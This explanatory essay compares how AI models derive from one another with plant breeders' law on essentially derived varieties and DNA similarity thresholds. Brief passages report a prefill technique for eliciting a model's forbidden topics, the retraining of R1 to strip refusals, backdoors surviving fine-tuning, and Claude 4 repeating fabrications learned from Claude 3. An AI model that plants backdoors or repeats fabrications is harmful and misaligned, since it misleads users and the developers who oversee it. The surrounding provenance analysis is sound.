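# Establishing whether one AI model was derived from another: lessons from plant breeders' law

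## What it means for one model to come from another

An AI model descends from another when its makers start from the other model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and change them. Developers do this constantly, because few organisations have the money and hardware to train a large model from nothing. The descent can matter later if a licence forbade it, if a rival wants credit for it, or if the newer model shares a fault with the older one and somebody has to work out who is responsible. Plant breeders face a similar question about new crops and flowers. Since 1991 an international treaty has given them a way to decide when a new variety is so closely derived from an older one that the older one's breeder keeps a say in its sale.

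The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for anyone to download. R1 refused to discuss subjects that are politically sensitive in China, so in 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained it to remove the refusals and published the result as R1 1776. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. According to Perplexity's documentation, *R1 1776*, human annotators and other language models checked more than 1,000 examples for evasive answers.

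Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, then examined a version of Perplexity's model with 70 billion weights. They wrote the opening words of the model's answer, as if it were already listing forbidden topics, let it continue, and used each topic it produced to start another search. The refusals returned in a compressed 8-bit form of the model, but not at full precision.

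Suppose a business had built a news service on the compressed version, and its readers complained about refusals. Perplexity could blame DeepSeek for putting them there, DeepSeek could reply that Perplexity had undertaken to remove them and had told the public it succeeded, and either could blame whoever compressed the model. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, list dispersed responsibility among the harms that arise when several firms contribute to one AI product. They connect it to the problem of "many hands", an older worry about computerised work, in which blame shifts from party to party or disappears.

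### How developers make one model from another

A language model is a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture fixes their order, and the weights are numbers used in them. Training starts with random weights. The training program repeatedly feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The model's abilities end up spread across the weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the full download of a model with 7 billion weights at about 15 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can continue training the model from those weights.

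Fine-tuning is the most literal way to derive one model from another. The developer starts with the base model's weights instead of random ones and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Every weight may change, but most change very little.

A variant of fine-tuning that needs less computation leaves the base weights unchanged. It trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin grids of numbers. The software multiplies the two grids together and adds the result to one of the base model's large grids. If the large grid *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 consists of a grid *B* of 4,096 by 8 and a grid *A* of 8 by 4,096, about 65,500 numbers in all, and the adapted model computes with *W + BA*. Developers can save that sum in a new file, which then inherits *W* just as any fine-tune does. They can also publish *A*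 and *B* by themselves, in a file that contains no inherited weights but does nothing without the base model. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the ways in which AI models depend on one another, still counts adapters as adaptations of the base model.

Continued pretraining is fine-tuning with far more text, often in a new language or field, so the weights change more, though they are still inherited from the original model. No sharp line separates the two procedures, and there is no agreed amount of training after which a model no longer counts as derived from the one that supplied its starting weights.

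Merging needs no training at all. The developer takes two or more models of the same shape and averages them, weight by weight. In a common recipe, task arithmetic, the developer starts from a base *B* and adds a share λ of each fine-tuned model's departure from it:

*W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)*

Multiplying this out gives the base a share of 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. If both λs are 0.3, the merge is 30 per cent one fine-tune, 30 per cent the other and 40 per cent base. A merge therefore inherits weights from every parent, in proportions its maker chose. Thakur and Khoury (2026) call this partial lineage in *Training Leaves Traces*. Only a test can show whether a fault that one parent contributes at 30 per cent strength still affects the merge.

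A developer prunes a model by setting to zero the weights that seem to contribute least, perhaps a third or a half of the total. The remaining weights come straight from the base model. Quantisation saves space by rounding every weight to one of a limited set of values, so each weight in the copy approximates the original. Bin Adil and Aamir worked with a quantised copy of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, that took up only 4.4 gigabytes.

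Rounding may explain what happened to Perplexity's model. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart and retraining moved a weight from 0.412 to 0.414, both numbers round to 0.41, so rounding erases the edit. The forum discussion *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* offers this explanation only as a guess, since nobody there had measured how far the weights moved. The explanation is also slightly too simple, because a weight close to a rounding boundary will cross it and change by a whole step, so part of the edit should survive in exaggerated form.

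Distillation differs from all of these because it transfers a model's output. One model, the teacher, answers many prompts, and a developer trains another, the student, to imitate the answers. A student that started from random weights inherits none of the teacher's weights, and Thakur and Khoury class the two as unrelated even if the imitation is perfect. The student can still acquire the teacher's traits. Hong and colleagues recount that Anthropic found its Claude 4 model repeating fabrications from Claude 3, whose output Anthropic had accidentally scraped from the web and trained on.

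A student can also start from a third party's weights, as the 70-billion-weight version of R1 did. DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on text generated by the full-sized R1. The model that Perplexity set out to correct therefore got its weights from Meta and its political refusals from DeepSeek. An investigator who traced only the weights would have identified Meta as the source, though Meta had nothing to do with the refusals.

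### Descent, direction, sufficiency and responsibility

"Model B came from model A" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the rest.

In the narrow sense, model B descends from model A if somebody loaded A's weights and changed them into B's. An investigator can usually observe only resemblance, which falls a little short of showing descent. Thakur and Khoury's test, for instance, looks for a common ancestor. Two companies that each fine-tuned Llama have related models, even if neither took anything from the other.

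Resemblance also doesn't show which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever model the investigator starts from, so they rely on outside records for the direction, and the obvious record is the upload date. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, checked more than 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and found that the parent was uploaded before the child in 99.73 per cent of them. Upload order is therefore a very good guide in ordinary cases, but this figure comes from uploaders who declared their model's parent, and disputes tend to involve people who did not. A company may also develop a model in private and publish it only after a rival who obtained an early copy has published theirs. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning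 Ecosystem*, note that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that same date. Horwitz and colleagues also found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models had been deleted, including a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to which 3,038 references still pointed. If someone uploads a deleted model again, it will appear newer than the models derived from it.

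Another question is sufficiency, meaning whether enough of the original model survived for the descent to matter. The answer depends on the purpose of asking. For a fault, the test is whether it still works in the descendant. Experimenters have planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) in base models and found them still working after fine-tuning. Other faults are easier to lose. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, and found 419 fine-tuned descendants. The flaws were in the files and architectures rather than in what the models had learned. A common one is the use of Python's pickle file format, which can run an attacker's code when someone opens the file. One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier with more than 655,000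 downloads, had 24 fine-tuned descendants, some of which kept the dangerous format. A developer can remove that flaw and keep the whole model by saving the same weights in a safe format.

Knowing a model's full ancestry does not settle who is responsible, which is a matter for law and contract. Perplexity never concealed that R1 1776 came from R1, but that does not make the imaginary dispute over the news service easier to resolve. The outcome would depend on who knew of the refusals, who promised what, and who tested the version that the business ran. Often the parties cannot find these things out. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term *accountability horizon* for the limit of what a firm can see, which rarely extends past the companies it has contracts with.

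### How much descent goes unrecorded

Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models for 2025, and Bin Adil and Aamir counted 2.9 million repositories on the site in July 2026. Constellation Research quotes a report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built on a single family, Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones every day through the first seven months of 2026.

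An uploader can name a model's parent in a field on its page, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of models had a parent named, so more than 70 per cent did not. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the same work as showing that more than 60 per cent of models document no parentage, but Horwitz and colleagues use "over 60%" for models with no documentation of any kind, and again for the part of their map of descent that is still blank. Some of the models without a named parent have none to name because their makers trained them from scratch, but it is unknown how many.

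The records also get worse with each generation. Laufer and colleagues analysed 1.86 million models and found that a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's. The licence changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 links between parent and child. These changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes against the terms of the original. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 5 per cent of language models are five or more generations from the root model.

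Even careful developers can miss some of the models their own model derives from. The research institute AI2 avoided using Llama directly for its open model OLMo 3 because of Llama's licence. Hong and colleagues traced OLMo 3's ancestry by hand and found Llama in it. One of OLMo 3's training sets included prompts from another dataset, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten those prompts.

### Why plants

Borrowing from biology, Laufer and colleagues treated the descriptive labels on each model's page (its licence, languages, task and so on) as its DNA and measured how much relatives had in common. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two children of one parent were more alike than either was to the parent. Random mutation would not produce this pattern, which arises because developers all push their models in similar directions. The study compared only labels, so it doesn't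 show how closely the models' weights resemble each other.

Plant breeding, unlike evolutionary biology, has a body of law that had to decide when one variety counts as derived from another. The UPOV Convention, the treaty that governs breeders' rights, defines a *variety* roughly as a group of plants within a species that share a set of characteristics, differ from every other group in at least one of them, and stay the same when propagated. Golden Delicious is a variety of apple. A plant's *genotype* is the particular DNA it carries. Its *phenotype* is what a grower can observe, such as height, petal colour, yield or disease resistance, and depends on both the genotype and the growing conditions. A model's weights correspond roughly to the genotype, its behaviour to the phenotype, and the user's prompt partly to growing conditions such as soil and weather.

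Every new plant variety descends from older ones, because breeders either cross two varieties and select among the offspring or notice a mutant branch and propagate it. If all descent gave the earlier breeder a claim, nobody could breed anything without permission from a long line of predecessors. But without any such claim, a competitor could find a mutant of a successful rose with slightly paler petals and sell it as a new variety. The drafters of the treaty's 1991 version therefore had to decide which descent gives the earlier breeder a claim, and they singled out the "essentially derived variety", one that comes mainly from a single initial variety and keeps its essential characteristics.

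Model developers build on one another's work under much the same pressure as plant breeders, but the analogy between models and plants is imperfect. An ordinary cross takes about half its genes from each parent, while a developer merging two models can combine their weights in any ratio. Distillation fits the analogy even less well. A breeder can reproduce a rival plant's phenotype without its genotype by selecting from unrelated stock until the plants look alike. A student model trained from random weights is similar in that it inherits none of the teacher's weights. However, the breeder only had the rival's plant to look at, while the student learned from answers the teacher produced, possibly millions of them, and can pick up the teacher's faults.

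## How plant breeders' law defines derivation

Plant breeders may use a competitor's protected variety to breed a new one without permission or payment. This rule, the breeder's exemption, goes back to the first UPOV treaty of 1961. Before 1991, a breeder could also sell the new variety if it was clearly distinguishable from every known variety. Even a trivial difference could satisfy that test.

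In *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (2026), a case about mandarins before England's High Court of Justice, lawyers for the supermarket chain Asda illustrated the weakness with a hypothetical apple. One breeder spends years and a lot of money developing a crisp, juicy variety. A competitor then introduces a mutation that puts a tiny spot at the base of each leaf. Nobody who eats the apple will notice the spot, but it makes the variety distinct, so the competitor can obtain separate rights in it and sell trees to the original breeder's customers.

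Rose breeders had faced the problem in practice. In 1985 the European Commission decided that a breeder could not use a licence to claim rights in mutants that the licensed grower had developed from the breeder's protected roses, although it accepted that a mutant could become "a best-seller overnight". The legal scholar Sven Bostyn recounted the dispute at the *Seminar on the Impact of Policy on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2019), held by UPOV, the organisation that administers the treaty.

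Genetic engineering weakened the original breeder's position. Conventional breeding is slow, so a successful variety usually had several years on the market before a rival could build on it. The new techniques shortened that lead. A company could also insert a patented gene into a breeder's protected variety and sell the modified plants without paying the breeder, who could not sell those plants without the company's consent.

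Under Article 14(5) of the 1991 treaty, anyone may still create an essentially derived variety (EDV) and obtain a breeder's right in it. But if the initial variety is protected, nobody may multiply, sell, import or export the EDV without the consent of the initial variety's breeder.

### The three conditions

Article 14(5)(b) sets three conditions, and an EDV must meet all of them:

1. It is "predominantly derived" from the initial variety, directly or through another predominantly derived variety, "while retaining the expression of the essential characteristics" that result from the initial variety's genotype.
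2. It is "clearly distinguishable from the initial variety".
3. It conforms to the initial variety in the expression of those essential characteristics, "except for the differences which result from the act of derivation".

The *expression* of a characteristic is the form it takes in the plant, such as pink for petal colour. According to UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023), characteristics are essential if they are fundamental to the variety as a whole. They should contribute to its main features, performance or value, and matter to somebody who grows, trades or uses it. Petal colour is probably essential in a rose but not in a carrot. Which characteristics are essential to a variety can change over time.

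Predominant derivation concerns the source of a variety's genes. The treaty's examples of ways to obtain an EDV include selecting a mutant, genetic engineering and backcrossing. In backcrossing, a breeder who wants one trait from a donor plant crosses the donor with a favoured variety, then repeatedly crosses the offspring with that variety, each time keeping plants that show the trait. Every backcross halves the donor's expected share of the genome, from 50 per cent in the original cross to 25 per cent after one backcross and about 1.6 per cent after five, so the result comes almost entirely from the favoured variety.

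An EDV must be clearly distinguishable from the protected variety, which separates it from a mere copy. The original breeder's right also covers a variety that is not clearly distinguishable from the protected one, but under a different clause of Article 14(5) and regardless of ancestry.

### "Retaining" and "except for"

A white mutant of a pink rose shows why lawyers find this definition hard. The mutant has not retained pink petals, which suggests that it is not an EDV. But the mutation that changed the colour was also the act of derivation, so the words "except for" suggest that a court should disregard the change and find that the mutant is an EDV.

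Each reading seems to make part of the text redundant. If a derived variety must keep every essential characteristic exactly as it was, the words "except for" have no effect. If a court disregards every difference that derivation produced, a mutant always meets the definition, because all its differences from its parent came from the mutation, and the drafters had no need to mention essential characteristics. In the mandarin case, each side made this argument against the other's reading.

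Asda proposed an interpretation that gives both phrases an effect, and the High Court accepted it. A variety that adds a characteristic and keeps the others can be an EDV, while one that loses or alters an essential characteristic cannot. This test is easy to apply to leaf spots and petals, but some traits fit either description. The Arctic Apple does not turn brown when cut because its developers silenced the genes responsible. One could call this a new characteristic or the loss of an old one. Bostyn used the same apple to show that lawyers could defend opposite conclusions about whether a variety is an EDV.

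The records of the 1991 conference don't resolve the matter. The delegates' draft described derivation "particularly through methods which have the effect of conserving the essential characteristics", and they replaced this with the phrase about retaining. Bart Kiewiet, president of the EU's plant variety office, argued in 2002 that the new phrase was a clumsy simplification and that nobody had meant to change the substance. Asda accepted that nobody had, but pointed out that the draft had also required the essential characteristics to survive. The delegates evidently knew the definition was unclear, because they passed a resolution asking UPOV to start drafting guidelines right after the conference.

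### The guidance of 2017 and 2023

UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2017) interpreted derivation narrowly. An essentially derived variety was to keep "virtually the whole genotype" of the initial variety, and the differences between them "should be one or very few". In 2019 a UPOV committee heard evidence that breeders understood the concept differently. After further debate, UPOV's Council adopted new notes on 27 October 2023.

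The 2023 notes treat varieties with a single parent differently from those with two or more. A variety that results from mutation, genetic modification or genome editing counts as predominantly derived for that reason alone, so nobody has to measure how similar it is to its parent. A variety with two or more parents counts only if its breeder selectively kept the genome of one, for example by repeated backcrossing. For these varieties, UPOV suggests that genetic similarity thresholds might be set for each crop, but gives no figures.

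The notes also warn that high similarity does not prove derivation. Two plants from the same cross may share most of their DNA although neither came from the other. Convergent breeding can have the same effect. If two breeders work separately with the same pool of plants, and both select for early ripening, short stems and suitability for machine harvesting, they will favour many of the same genes and may end up with very similar varieties. Emanuela Truffo, a lawyer writing for the horticultural producers' association AIPH, therefore argues in *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)* that experts can interpret a DNA test properly only after considering how the breeder made the variety.

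The most disputed change in the 2023 notes is that they set no upper limit on the number of differences an EDV may show and allow those differences to include essential characteristics. The law firm Cooley, in *UPOV Releases Explanatory Notes Further Defining Protection for Essentially Derived Varieties*, describes this as removing the limit on *genetic* differences. That overstates the change, because this part of the notes explains the clause about conformity in characteristics, and the notes elsewhere still require an EDV to keep almost the whole genome of the initial variety. A small genetic change can alter many visible traits. For instance, doubling a plant's chromosomes tends to enlarge all its organs, as Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek observe in *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?* (2020).

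Cooley is more convincing in warning that the change blurs the boundary with the breeder's exemption. If a mutant is always predominantly derived, and may differ in any number of ways, including essential ones, it is hard to see which mutants breeders can still sell freely. Yet the notes keep the original contradiction, because one paragraph still says that an EDV must retain the expression of the essential characteristics, and the new tolerance for differences applies only to the clause containing "except for". A court that treats retention as a separate requirement can follow much of the guidance and still find that the white rose is not an EDV.

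The notes are not binding either. Only the treaty's text creates obligations for UPOV's members, and breeders sue under national laws, whose wording varies. The United States copied the three conditions into its statute in 1994, and Cooley still expects litigants there to cite the new notes. Truffo hopes court-appointed experts will follow them. According to HortiDaily's *Breeders welcome the adoption of the new explanatory notes*, breeders asked all UPOV members to change their laws to match the notes.

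### One initial variety, many descendants

UPOV infers from the word "predominantly" that a variety can derive from only one initial variety. It also says that an EDV cannot be an initial variety. Suppose Breeder 1 creates variety A by ordinary crossing and selection, Breeder 2 finds a mutant of A and calls it B, and Breeder 3 finds a mutant of B and calls it C. If B and C both meet the definition, both are EDVs of A. Breeder 2 has no claim over C, even though C came directly from B.

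| Varieties with protection | Consent needed to sell B | Consent needed to sell C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Breeders 1 and 2 | Breeders 1 and 3 |
| A only | Breeder 1 | Breeder 1 |
| B and C only | Breeder 2 | Breeder 3 |

The last row applies if A never had protection or if its protection has ended. B does not become the initial variety in that case, so Breeder 2 still gets nothing from C. Protection is also territorial, so Breeder 1 may control C in one country but not in a neighbouring one. Krieger and colleagues explain that the drafters wanted to avoid "dependency pyramids", in which the breeder of each new variety would owe something to every breeder before them. The drafters reserved the extra reward for the person who did the original crossing and selection.

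A's reach extends far along the chain but is limited, because each descendant must conform to A, not merely to its immediate parent. Each must also come predominantly from A or from a variety that itself comes predominantly from A. If each generation kept 97 per cent of the previous one's genome, the tenth would keep about 74 per cent of A's, well short of almost all of it.

This rule would be a poor guide to blame if applied to AI models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a harmless base model on poisoned data that plants a backdoor, and somebody else quantises the result. The backdoor in the quantised copy came from the fine-tuned model, but the rule would trace the copy to the base. A merge of two fine-tunes of the same base would also be traced to that base, but an equal mixture of two unrelated models would have no initial variety, even if it inherited a fault from one of them.

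### The European and Australian versions

The EU's lawmakers tried to avoid the contradiction by omitting the phrase about retaining essential characteristics from Article 13(6) of Regulation 2100/94, which still requires predominant derivation. The article also moves the word "essential", so that an EDV is a variety that, apart from the differences due to derivation, "conforms essentially to the initial variety in the expression of the characteristics". The white rose would very probably be an EDV under this wording, since it comes wholly from the pink one and differs only through the mutation. Krieger and colleagues list seven countries, including France and Germany, whose national laws use the same definition. Bostyn nevertheless considered it unsettled whether the different wording has any practical effect, because some lawyers argue that courts must interpret the regulation in the light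 of the treaty.

Australia took the opposite approach in its Plant Breeder's Rights Act of 1994, which requires an EDV to retain the essential characteristics of its parent and to lack "any important (as distinct from cosmetic) features that differentiate it". The apple with spotted leaves would be an EDV, but an apple that kept every good quality of its parent and gained resistance to a serious disease would not. Nor would a white rose, if white petals count as important. Nik Hulse, head of plant breeder's rights at the government agency IP Australia, told Marcel Bruins in an interview that mutants and genetically modified varieties always meet the requirement of predominant derivation but may fail the other requirements.

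Australia may yet change its test. In *UPOV discussions of the definition of essentially derived varieties (EDV)*, IP Australia reports that most submissions to a 2021 consultation favoured following UPOV's new approach, which was then a draft. Some respondents feared that following it would discourage investment in new breeding techniques. IP Australia (2026) raised the question again in an August discussion paper.

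Because of these differences, genetic evidence alone may not settle whether a variety is an EDV. A German court and an Australian court could accept the same DNA results, agree that one rose is a mutant of another, and still disagree about whether the mutant is an EDV.

### How broad should the concept be?

Breeders' associations generally want a broad definition. The American Seed Trade Association, in *UPOV Council Adopts New Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023), described the new notes as in line with breeders' own understanding. Krieger and colleagues make the fullest case for a broad definition; Krieger works for CIOPORA, an association of fruit and ornamental breeders. They argue that crossing and selecting a new fruit or ornamental can take up to 20 years, whereas someone who notices a mutant can market it immediately. Colour mutants were also one of the main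 reasons for introducing the concept of essential derivation, they argue, so a definition that excluded them would defeat its purpose. They add that people choose which variety to mutate because they want the qualities it already has.

Supporters of a broad definition also reject the idea that the concept exists only to stop plagiarism. Seed World's *EDV Principle* (2021) argues that a red or white mutant of a pink rose should be an EDV even though it is not a copy, and that the treaty deals with copies in a separate clause on varieties that are not clearly distinguishable. That clause does cover near-identical plants, but it would not cover the apple with spotted leaves, which is the sort of imitation people usually mean by plagiarism in plant breeding.

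Bostyn supports a broad concept of EDVs by citing a vote at the 1991 conference, where Germany proposed to confine EDVs to direct descendants with "a very small number of modifications" and lost by 14 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions. The vote is weaker evidence than it looks. A British delegate criticised the same phrase because a few modifications might have a large effect on a variety. Somebody who objected to counting differences for that reason could still support a test of how important the differences are, as Australia later did. Bostyn's suggestion that any variety retaining the essential characteristics should be an EDV would also seem to exclude the colour mutants that Bostyn wants to include.

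The Italian lawyer Roberto Manno, who prefers a narrow concept of derivation, praised the certainty of the Australian test in a 2019 white paper. He objected to extending a breeder's right to a variety merely because it was bred from a protected plant, however many new characteristics it has. In *Essentially Derived Varieties in View of New Breeding Technologies* (2021), the Swiss patent attorney Michael Kock proposed a compromise similar to the Australian approach. According to the High Court of Justice's summary, Kock's scheme has a black zone for clear EDVs, a white zone for clear non-EDVs, and a grey zone for varieties that must be decided case by case.

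In 2019, New Zealand's government argued that if genuine improvements count as EDVs, breeders may stop using other people's protected varieties in their programmes. Companies that already own many varieties could keep using those, but a newcomer might have only unprotected ones to work with. Bostyn answered that every enforceable intellectual property right burdens later innovators to some extent, and that nobody will invest in the original variety if the right is worthless. Neither side offered figures to settle the disagreement. Bostyn also suggested a possible compromise, in which anyone could sell a derived variety but would owe compensation to the initial variety's breeder.

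### Who has to prove derivation

The office that grants breeders' rights does not check whether one variety derives from another, and the treaty gives it no role in deciding this. It protects an EDV on the same terms as any other variety. Paragraphs 32 to 34 of the 2023 notes leave it to the holder of the right in the initial variety to claim derivation. The holder can begin with evidence of predominant derivation, such as a genetic comparison, or with evidence that the two varieties share essential characteristics.

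According to UPOV, that evidence may sometimes justify requiring the other breeder to prove that the variety is *not* an EDV, for instance by disclosing its breeding history. The 2017 notes called this a "reversal of the burden of proof". The 2023 notes keep the procedure without using that phrase.

Shifting the burden makes sense because the breeder of the newer variety usually has the records. An outsider may have only two plants to compare, while that breeder can show which parents they crossed, and when. The records could show that two suspiciously similar varieties are siblings or products of convergent breeding. But the notes don't specify how much evidence the claimant must produce before the burden shifts, and they don't bind national courts. A breeding history may also not resolve the whole dispute. In the mandarin case, Asda did not contest that the newer variety came from the older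 one, and the argument was about which characteristics were essential.

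## Genetic distance studies and their thresholds

Since the late 1990s, the seed industry has tried to set a threshold for each crop for how similar the DNA of two varieties must be before the breeder of the newer one has to explain its origin.

### Turning DNA into a score

Laboratories usually compare varieties at a sample of places in the genome, called markers, where varieties of the crop tend to differ, rather than across the whole genome. For AFLP markers (amplified fragment length polymorphisms), a technician cuts the DNA with enzymes, copies some of the fragments and sorts them by length, so that each length shows up as a band. A variety either has a given band or lacks it. At an SSR marker (simple sequence repeat, or microsatellite), a short run of DNA letters repeats, perhaps 12 times in one variety and 17 in another, so a single marker can have many variants. A SNP (single nucleotide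 polymorphism) is one letter that differs between varieties, and it usually has only two variants. One SNP therefore gives less information than one SSR, but a chip can read tens of thousands of SNPs at once.

AFLP results go into a table with a row for each band and a column for each variety, with 1 for a band and 0 for none. For any two varieties, let *a* be the number of bands that both have, *b* the number that only the first has, *c* the number that only the second has, and *d* the number that appear elsewhere in the table but in neither of the two. Three common formulas for similarity use these counts:

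*Jaccard = a / (a + b + c)*

*Dice = 2a / (2a + b + c)*

*Simple matching = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)*

Suppose two lettuces have 100 bands each and share 96 of them. Then *a* is 96, and *b* and *c* are both 4. The pair scores 0.92 on Jaccard (96/104) and 0.96 on Dice (192/200). The simple matching score also depends on which other varieties are in the table. If the table has 200 rows, the pair scores 0.96, but if adding varieties brings it to 400 rows, the same pair scores 0.98.

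The choice of formula can decide a case. Lettuce breeders regard a Jaccard score above 0.96 as suspicious. If the two lettuces shared 97 bands, they would score 0.94 on Jaccard, below the threshold, but 0.97 on Dice. The two scores differ unless the varieties match completely or not at all, and a Jaccard score of 0.96 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.98.

Maize breeders mostly compare inbred lines, in which the two copies of each chromosome are almost identical. They use Rogers' distance, which for a pair of inbred lines is the share of markers at which the lines differ. Similarity is one minus that share.

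### Where to draw the line

To choose a threshold, researchers need some pairs known to be derived and others known to be independent. Among 83 rose varieties, including 13 groups of mutants, every mutant had a Jaccard score above 0.96 with its original on AFLP markers. All pairs of separately bred varieties scored below 0.80, and three-quarters of them scored below 0.50. Any threshold between 0.80 and 0.96 would have classified all these pairs correctly.

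Mutants score so high because a mutation may alter a single gene, which a few hundred markers will almost certainly miss. A UPOV paper on roses mentions mutants of a cut rose that showed no AFLP differences from the original, and mutants of a garden rose that differed at 5 of 629 markers. For the same reason, a near-perfect score cannot show whether a plant is a mutant or a mislabelled copy.

Vosman, Esselink and van Eeuwijk (2003), in *The Use of Microsatellites for Identifying Putative EDV's in Rose*, proposed a method from forensic science for assessing suspected mutants without a similarity threshold. They estimated how likely an independently bred rose would be to match the protected one's DNA profile by chance. They recorded the profiles of 367 hybrid tea roses at two SSR markers. The most common profile occurred in 13 per cent of varieties at one marker and 10 per cent at the other.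 If the markers vary independently, the chance of matching at both is the product of the two frequencies, which they put at around 1 per cent at most.

If a breeder already suspects one variety, a 1 per cent chance of a coincidental match is low enough that a match needs explaining. A match found by searching is weaker evidence, because at that rate a search through 367 unrelated roses would turn up three or four matches by luck. Adding more markers would solve this problem cheaply.

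Backcrossed varieties are much harder to classify than mutants. Each backcross halves the donor's expected share of the genome, so the recurrent parent (the variety the breeder keeps crossing back to) should supply 75 per cent after one backcross, 87.5 per cent after two and 93.75 per cent after three. But plants inherit chromosomes in long blocks, so individual lines vary a good deal around these averages. Some lines from an ordinary cross will have more of one parent's genome than some backcrossed lines do.

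Moving the threshold between the two groups therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the parent's share follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A threshold of 62.5 per cent, halfway between the average for lines with no backcross and the average for lines with one, would wrongly flag about 11 per cent of lines from ordinary crosses and miss about 11 per cent of backcrossed lines. Raising it to 70 per cent would cut false positives to about 2 per cent but miss 31 per cent of backcrossed lines. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the halfway threshold would misclassify less than 1 per cent of each group.

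Heckenberger, Bohn and colleagues (2005), in *Identification of essentially derived varieties with molecular markers*, used computer simulations to study what determines this variation. Slides on the same approach that UPOV circulated to a maize working group list the conditions that reduce it: more and longer chromosomes, more markers, and markers spaced evenly along the genome. An investigator can control only the number and spacing of the markers.

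The slides also describe a procedure for cases where the investigator knows both parents of the suspected line. The investigator first measures the similarity *s* between the parents and the similarity *g* between the suspected line and the recurrent parent. Where the parents have the same variant, the offspring will match both of them whatever its breeding history, so only the other markers are informative. If *p* is the recurrent parent's share of the genome, then:

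*g = p + (1 − p)s*, so *p = (g − s) / (1 − s)*

The investigator next simulates many lines from ordinary crosses and from single backcrosses, then picks the threshold that gives an acceptable error rate.

The equation shows why similarity is an unreliable measure of ancestry. If two maize lines match at 70 per cent of markers, the offspring of an ordinary cross between them will match each parent at 85 per cent on average. If the parents match at only 20 per cent, even a line backcrossed once will match its recurrent parent at only 80 per cent on average.

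An error rate also depends on what counts as derivation. Heckenberger (2004), in *Identification of essentially derived varieties in maize (Zea mays L.)*, noted that maize breeders had not agreed how many backcrosses to a protected line were acceptable. Until they did, if a test flagged a line with a single backcross, one breeder could call the result correct and another could call it a false positive.

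### The lettuce study

The International Seed Federation (ISF), the seed industry's worldwide association, set its lettuce threshold by a simpler method. UPOV's *Article 14(5) of the 1991 Act* (2007) reproduces the protocol, which cites a 2004 article by Fred van Eeuwijk and J. R. Law for the statistics. The lettuce study covered 83 commercial varieties: 35 butterheads for greenhouses, 21 butterheads for open fields and 27 crispheads, the type that includes iceberg. Within each type, the researchers ranked all pairs by Jaccard similarity and found the score that only 5 per cent of pairs exceeded. They then checked whether the history of those pairs explained their similarity. They chose 0.96 as the threshold for all three types.

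This method would find a most similar 5 per cent in any collection, even one with no derived varieties. The 35 greenhouse butterheads form 595 pairs, so about 30 would fall in that group even if every breeder had worked independently. The case for 0.96 therefore depends on the explanations for those pairs' similarity. The protocol reports convincing explanations for "a number of" the butterhead pairs but does not give the number.

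A test for AI models needs the same two reference groups: models known to descend from one another, and pairs of unrelated models as a baseline. Researchers can create the first group far more easily than breeders can, by fine-tuning or merging models themselves. The baseline is harder to assemble for large models because few organisations train them from scratch. A threshold worked out for one way of scoring models would not be valid for another, just as the lettuce figure is not valid for Dice scores.

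### The industry's thresholds and what they trigger

ISF's thresholds differ by crop in their units as well as their values:

| Crop and year of adoption | What breeders compare | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Perennial ryegrass, 2002 | Squared Euclidean distance, with 60 plants per variety | 7 or lower |
| Lettuce, 2004 | Jaccard similarity on AFLPs | Above 0.96 |
| Oilseed rape, 2007 | Dice similarity | Above 0.85 |
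| Cotton, 2007 | Parentage | Two or more backcrosses, or 87.5% parentage |
| Maize, 2007 | Similarity on at least 150 SSRs | 82%, with a second threshold at 90% |
| Maize, 2014 | Similarity on 3,072 SNPs | 91%, with a second threshold at 95% |

Seed World's *Hot Topics* also lists guidelines for button mushrooms.

The ryegrass figure is a distance that sums squared differences across the markers, so a lower number means closer varieties, and the figure can exceed 1. The oilseed rape guideline also calls its 0.85 threshold a "genetic distance", but it must be a similarity, because the procedure starts when a pair scores above 0.85. The equivalent threshold on the Jaccard formula would be about 0.74.

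ISF concluded that it could not set a DNA threshold for cotton because plants of the same variety differ too much from one another. It used parentage instead, with a threshold of 87.5 per cent, the share of the genome expected from the recurrent parent after two backcrosses. Heckenberger pointed out that pedigree figures give only the expected share, which can differ from the actual one, and that a reliable pedigree is rarely available for a suspected EDV. A claimant in a cotton dispute has to infer the parentage from the plants until the other breeder discloses the records.

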